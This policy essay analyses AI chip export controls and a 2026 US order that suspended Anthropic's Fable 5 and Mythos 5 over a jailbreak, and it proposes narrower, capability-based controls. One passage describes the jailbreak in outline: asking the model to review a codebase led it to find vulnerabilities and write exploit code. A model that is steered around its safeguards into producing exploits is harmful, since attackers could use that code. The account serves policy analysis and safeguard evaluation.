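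Huawei also depended on foreign production. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that Huawei got through 2024 and 2025 on a stockpile of chip parts made by TSMC in Taiwan. It forecast that the stockpile would soon run out, but that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it. If SMIC succeeds, controls will matter less for finished chips and more for the equipment and memory that SMIC's customers need.

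Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Such statements can be self-serving, because a shortage excuses a weak model and makes a good one look more impressive. Prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. In one case in Epoch AI's list, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million in China. Few companies would pay double for smuggled hardware without a warranty if they could buy enough chips legally.

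The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less computing power or made them pay more for it. Epoch AI's central estimate implies China had somewhat under a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting chips Chinese companies rented abroad.

Reducing a country's total computing power does not necessarily weaken its best model. Kimi K3's training run needed the equivalent of at most about 7,000 H100s by Unemployment Labs' best estimate, less than half a percent of China's total. Even a control that halved China's supply would leave enough for several such runs. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and a shortage probably affects those uses more. It would also affect an agency that wants to run thousands of hacking agents at once, but this would not show up in a benchmark that tests one copy of a model.

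### The case for the controls and the case against

McGuire, who defends the controls, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its advantage instead of selling it. Defenders see smuggling and renting as evidence that the controls constrain their targets, and they want to close the gaps, as the November rule does. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for this reason.

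Critics reply that the controls shut American companies out of the Chinese market and shield China's chipmakers from competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia would profit from repeal, but the controls could plausibly help its Chinese rivals. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to help Huawei improve its software, but it has a good reason if it may lose that supply at any time. Revenue from China would also pay for research in the United States.

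The H20's history weakens this argument. When the United States allowed sales of the chip again, China restricted imports, so lifting the American controls may not bring the market back. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. The controls probably made private companies more willing to join that effort, but repealing the controls in 2026 would not undo the investments those companies have made since.

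The critics' best evidence is the gap between American and Chinese models. The best Chinese open-weight models trail by about four to eight months, and that gap has not clearly widened after four years of controls. At first glance, controls meant to hold back China's models should have widened it.

Defenders of the controls can answer that the gap would have closed without them. Suppose the lag was seven months both before a restriction and two years later. If Chinese developers with free access to chips would have cut it to one month, the restriction added six months to the lag. If the lag would have stayed at seven months, the restriction achieved nothing. If scarcity pushed developers into efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected, the restriction may even have helped them. The measured lag is the same in all three cases, and nobody can observe what it would have been without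 the restriction.

Comparisons between Chinese companies are only weak evidence of how chips affect capability. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 built full browser exploits that Kimi K3 could not, although Zhipu's models are consistent with the use of Hopper chips and Kimi K3 shows traces of the newer Blackwell chips. This suggests that newer chips were not the deciding factor, but the two companies also differ in staff, data and use of distillation. The months in 2025 when the H20 needed a licence are no better as a test, because smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China during that period, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI.

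The remote-access rule may provide a better test of whether chips matter. If BIS refuses most licences, companies that trained on rented Blackwell chips will lose much of their supply around 17 February 2027, while those that own older chips will be less affected. It would be good evidence that chips matter if the renters' models then fell behind the owners'. But American providers are also trying to stop distillation, so researchers would have to separate the effects of two restrictions that tightened at about the same time.

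## Export controls on models and on access to them

Chip controls affect AI models indirectly, by limiting the hardware developers can use. The US government has also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it required one company to get a licence before any foreigner could use two finished models. The licence requirement took effect within hours and cut off far more people than the spies and hackers officials were worried about.

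### Three ways a model can reach a foreigner

A provider can send a copy of a model's weights abroad, for example to a data centre in Japan. It can also let someone in Canada use the model through an API, so that only the model's answers cross the border. Or it can release the technology to a foreign national inside the United States. If the technology is controlled, US law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Giving an Indian engineer in a San Francisco office access to controlled weights could therefore require an export licence. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

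Model weights fit export law best, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the actual technology item. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect the provider's own foreign staff, not ordinary API users, who never receive the weights. API use fits the law worst because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

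### The control on weights that never took hold

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put closed model weights on the US control list. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. About 9,000 H100 chips running at 35% of their peak speed would take a year to do that many operations. According to Mondaq, BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

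Sending such weights to any other country would have required a licence. Companies from a group of allied countries could have received the weights without a licence if they met certain conditions, and BIS would normally have refused most other applicants. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on certain American chips, so a French developer could have needed US permission to send its own model to Brazil.

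The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models built on them if the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the largest published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would have stopped covering every closed model trained with fewer. This exemption made sense because withholding a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But the rule compared models by the computing power used to train them, which is only a rough guide to what they can do.

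The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule, and formally did so in a new rule it published on 19 November 2026 (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Holland & Knight note that the rescission removed the entry for model weights and the provision on weights trained abroad.

A provider therefore no longer needs a licence to send weights abroad simply because the model is large. The chip controls remain, and closed weights probably still count as "technology" under the export rules' general definition. BIS can also require a licence for a particular product by writing to the company that makes it, as it did in June.

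### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few security partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

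At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, News Times, 2026, reproducing a Bloomberg report). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

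| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected security partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding more partners |

The second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

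The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier against the Amazon technique. Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff on hand during the tests;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and send them its threat reports before publication;
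- provide computing power and staff for joint research.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years.

### What the two sides dispute

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David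 Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

Some lawyers and security specialists saw some merit in the government's position. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the argument that a quick, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can restore access later if the danger proves small but cannot take back what a hostile agency has already learned. Anthropic itself had said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

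Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. In later tests, described above, Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

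Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon report showed nothing new, but they do not rule out that the same technique could have done more on a harder target. Weak and strong models can both find simple flaws, so finding the same ones shows little about how much of Mythos 5's ability the technique unlocked. Testing that would have required using the technique on problems that only Mythos 5 could solve. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that answer. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. Its testers at CAISI agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes Sacks's description of a working "cyber weapon" hard to accept without more evidence.

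Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act is also hard to check. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), signed by four members of the House, asked when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether they had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to respond. Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw the model is easier to understand if officials gave it a verbal description and a few hours than if they gave it a full report and several days.

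### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. BIS had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it applied to every foreign national in the world.

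The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the Act requires. The second ground is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown find some factual basis for such a risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using the regulation to restrict people in every country.

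Both grounds also require an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies rely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

One of the government's two possible answers is that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities, so giving them access amounts to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Specialists can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The large Chinese campaigns against Claude show that distillation is more practical than this comparison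 implies. But a lawyer who asks Claude a few hundred questions has not copied it, so the distillation argument supports limits on bulk collection much better than a ban on all foreign users.

The other answer is that an individual reply might be controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain listed items, which include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some model outputs. A provider would then need a licence to send a foreigner working attack code, but not to help one with a tax return. To justify blocking the whole model on this theory, officials would have to show that its safeguards could not withhold the controlled answers, a factual question on which they and Anthropic disagreed.

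No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

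### What the order could and could not do

The order was very effective at making a provider act. Two models became unavailable within hours, and 18 days later the government had a new classifier and written promises, whereas a court case against a company can take years. The order also affected a company's decision to keep selling a model, which no usage policy governs.

Nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a German power company. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but then honest foreigners would have lost access while spies with false documents kept it. The order therefore had the same identification problem as a provider's bans.

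The letter did allow Anthropic to apply for individual licences. That works for a manufacturer with a few large foreign customers, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

Restricting foreign employees could have delayed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Anthropic's foreign staff were not exempt until 26 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that such a ban excludes most engineers at American labs, because up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born people are now citizens or permanent residents, but even a small excluded group may include the person who knows a particular classifier best.

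The order also could not affect open-weight models, because the export rules exempt published software. A foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used the open-weight Kimi K2.7 for everything described in the Amazon report. The order would have been more useful for restricting abilities that only Mythos 5 had, but Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners.

Some foreign organisations took the order as a reason to look elsewhere, or at least as a selling point. Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers abroad to consider open-weight models, so that they would control their own fate. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite these examples. They also note that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026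 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as price, because it began long before June. The advertisements show that competitors expected customers to worry about American controls, but they don't show how many customers left.

The order was also inconsistent with the rest of US policy. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, asked why a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop Britain from using American models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, called the approach chaotic. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions are lawful and necessary, the government should apply them to other companies' models with similar abilities. Ball's criticism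 is only partly fair, because chips and hacking models pose different dangers. Cato's is stronger, because GPT-5.5 could do the same work and stayed on sale.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

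| | US control on weights, January 2025 | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
| Use through an API | Not covered | Covered for all foreign persons | Not covered |
| Published weights | Exempt | No effect | Exempt |
| Status | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Draft |

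Like BIS before June, the Chinese draft treats the transfer of technology as an export, but not the use of a service. This suits China's AI companies, which can keep selling access abroad without checking each customer's nationality. It does little to prevent misuse, because a foreign criminal could still use a Chinese API or a downloaded Chinese model.

The draft could matter more for unreleased models. Open-source exports would have a simplified licensing process. If the final rules require a licence before a developer publishes new weights, Chinese officials could delay or stop a dangerous release. That would affect misuse everywhere, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But officials might instead use the power to keep commercially valuable models at home, or approve every release as a formality. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed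 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### What a narrower control would need

Anthropic's critics and defenders could both accept some government power to stop a model. Amodei had called for such a power days before the June order, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the order had no published criteria. Adequate criteria would have to specify which abilities justify a control, who tests for them, how a provider can get permission and how it can challenge a refusal.

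The threshold for export controls should depend on what a model can do. A limit based on training operations is easy to check, but it can miss capable models. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's training used the equivalent of at most about 7,000 H100s for up to three months. At 35% of peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 2025 threshold. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours.

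Officials could instead test whether a model, once jailbroken, helps an attacker substantially more than the best model anyone can download. This would keep the sensible part of the 2025 rule, which stopped controlling closed models once larger ones were public, but would compare abilities rather than size. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits in the control-list category it uses as a holding place for new technologies. Every developer would then know which abilities concern the government, though publishing the exact tests would make it easier to train models for them.

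The evaluator should be able to contradict the officials who want a restriction. CAISI has the expertise and has tested Fable 5's safeguards, but it is part of the Commerce Department, and the Secretary also oversees BIS, which issues the order. A second opinion from an outside laboratory or the UK's AISI would make the finding more credible. Evaluators should get the jailbreak itself, and the provider should get it at the same time because the provider is best placed to repair the safeguard.

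A workable licence would cover a type of access rather than each foreign user. A provider could have general permission to serve foreigners through an API as long as its safeguards passed the government's tests. It would need separate permission to send weights abroad or to offer a version with fewer safeguards, because those mistakes are harder to correct. The list of approved organisations in the June letter was a start, but it came two weeks late. Employees who maintain the safeguards should keep their access throughout, subject to security checks.

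Finally, a provider needs an appeal that is faster than an ordinary lawsuit. Legion's case ended without a ruling because the government lifted the order, and the next order could be just as short. Officials could still act immediately in an emergency, as Loveless's cautious reading recommends, but the order would expire after, say, two weeks unless they showed the evidence to an independent judge. Customers such as Legion should also be able to give the judge evidence of the harm the order causes, because a provider that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate quietly.

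Under such a system, officials in June would have asked CAISI to try the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and run the same tasks on Kimi K2.7. If the results had matched Anthropic's, Fable 5 would have stayed available while the company trained its classifier. If the technique had unlocked Mythos 5's strongest abilities, the government would have had good reason to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans.
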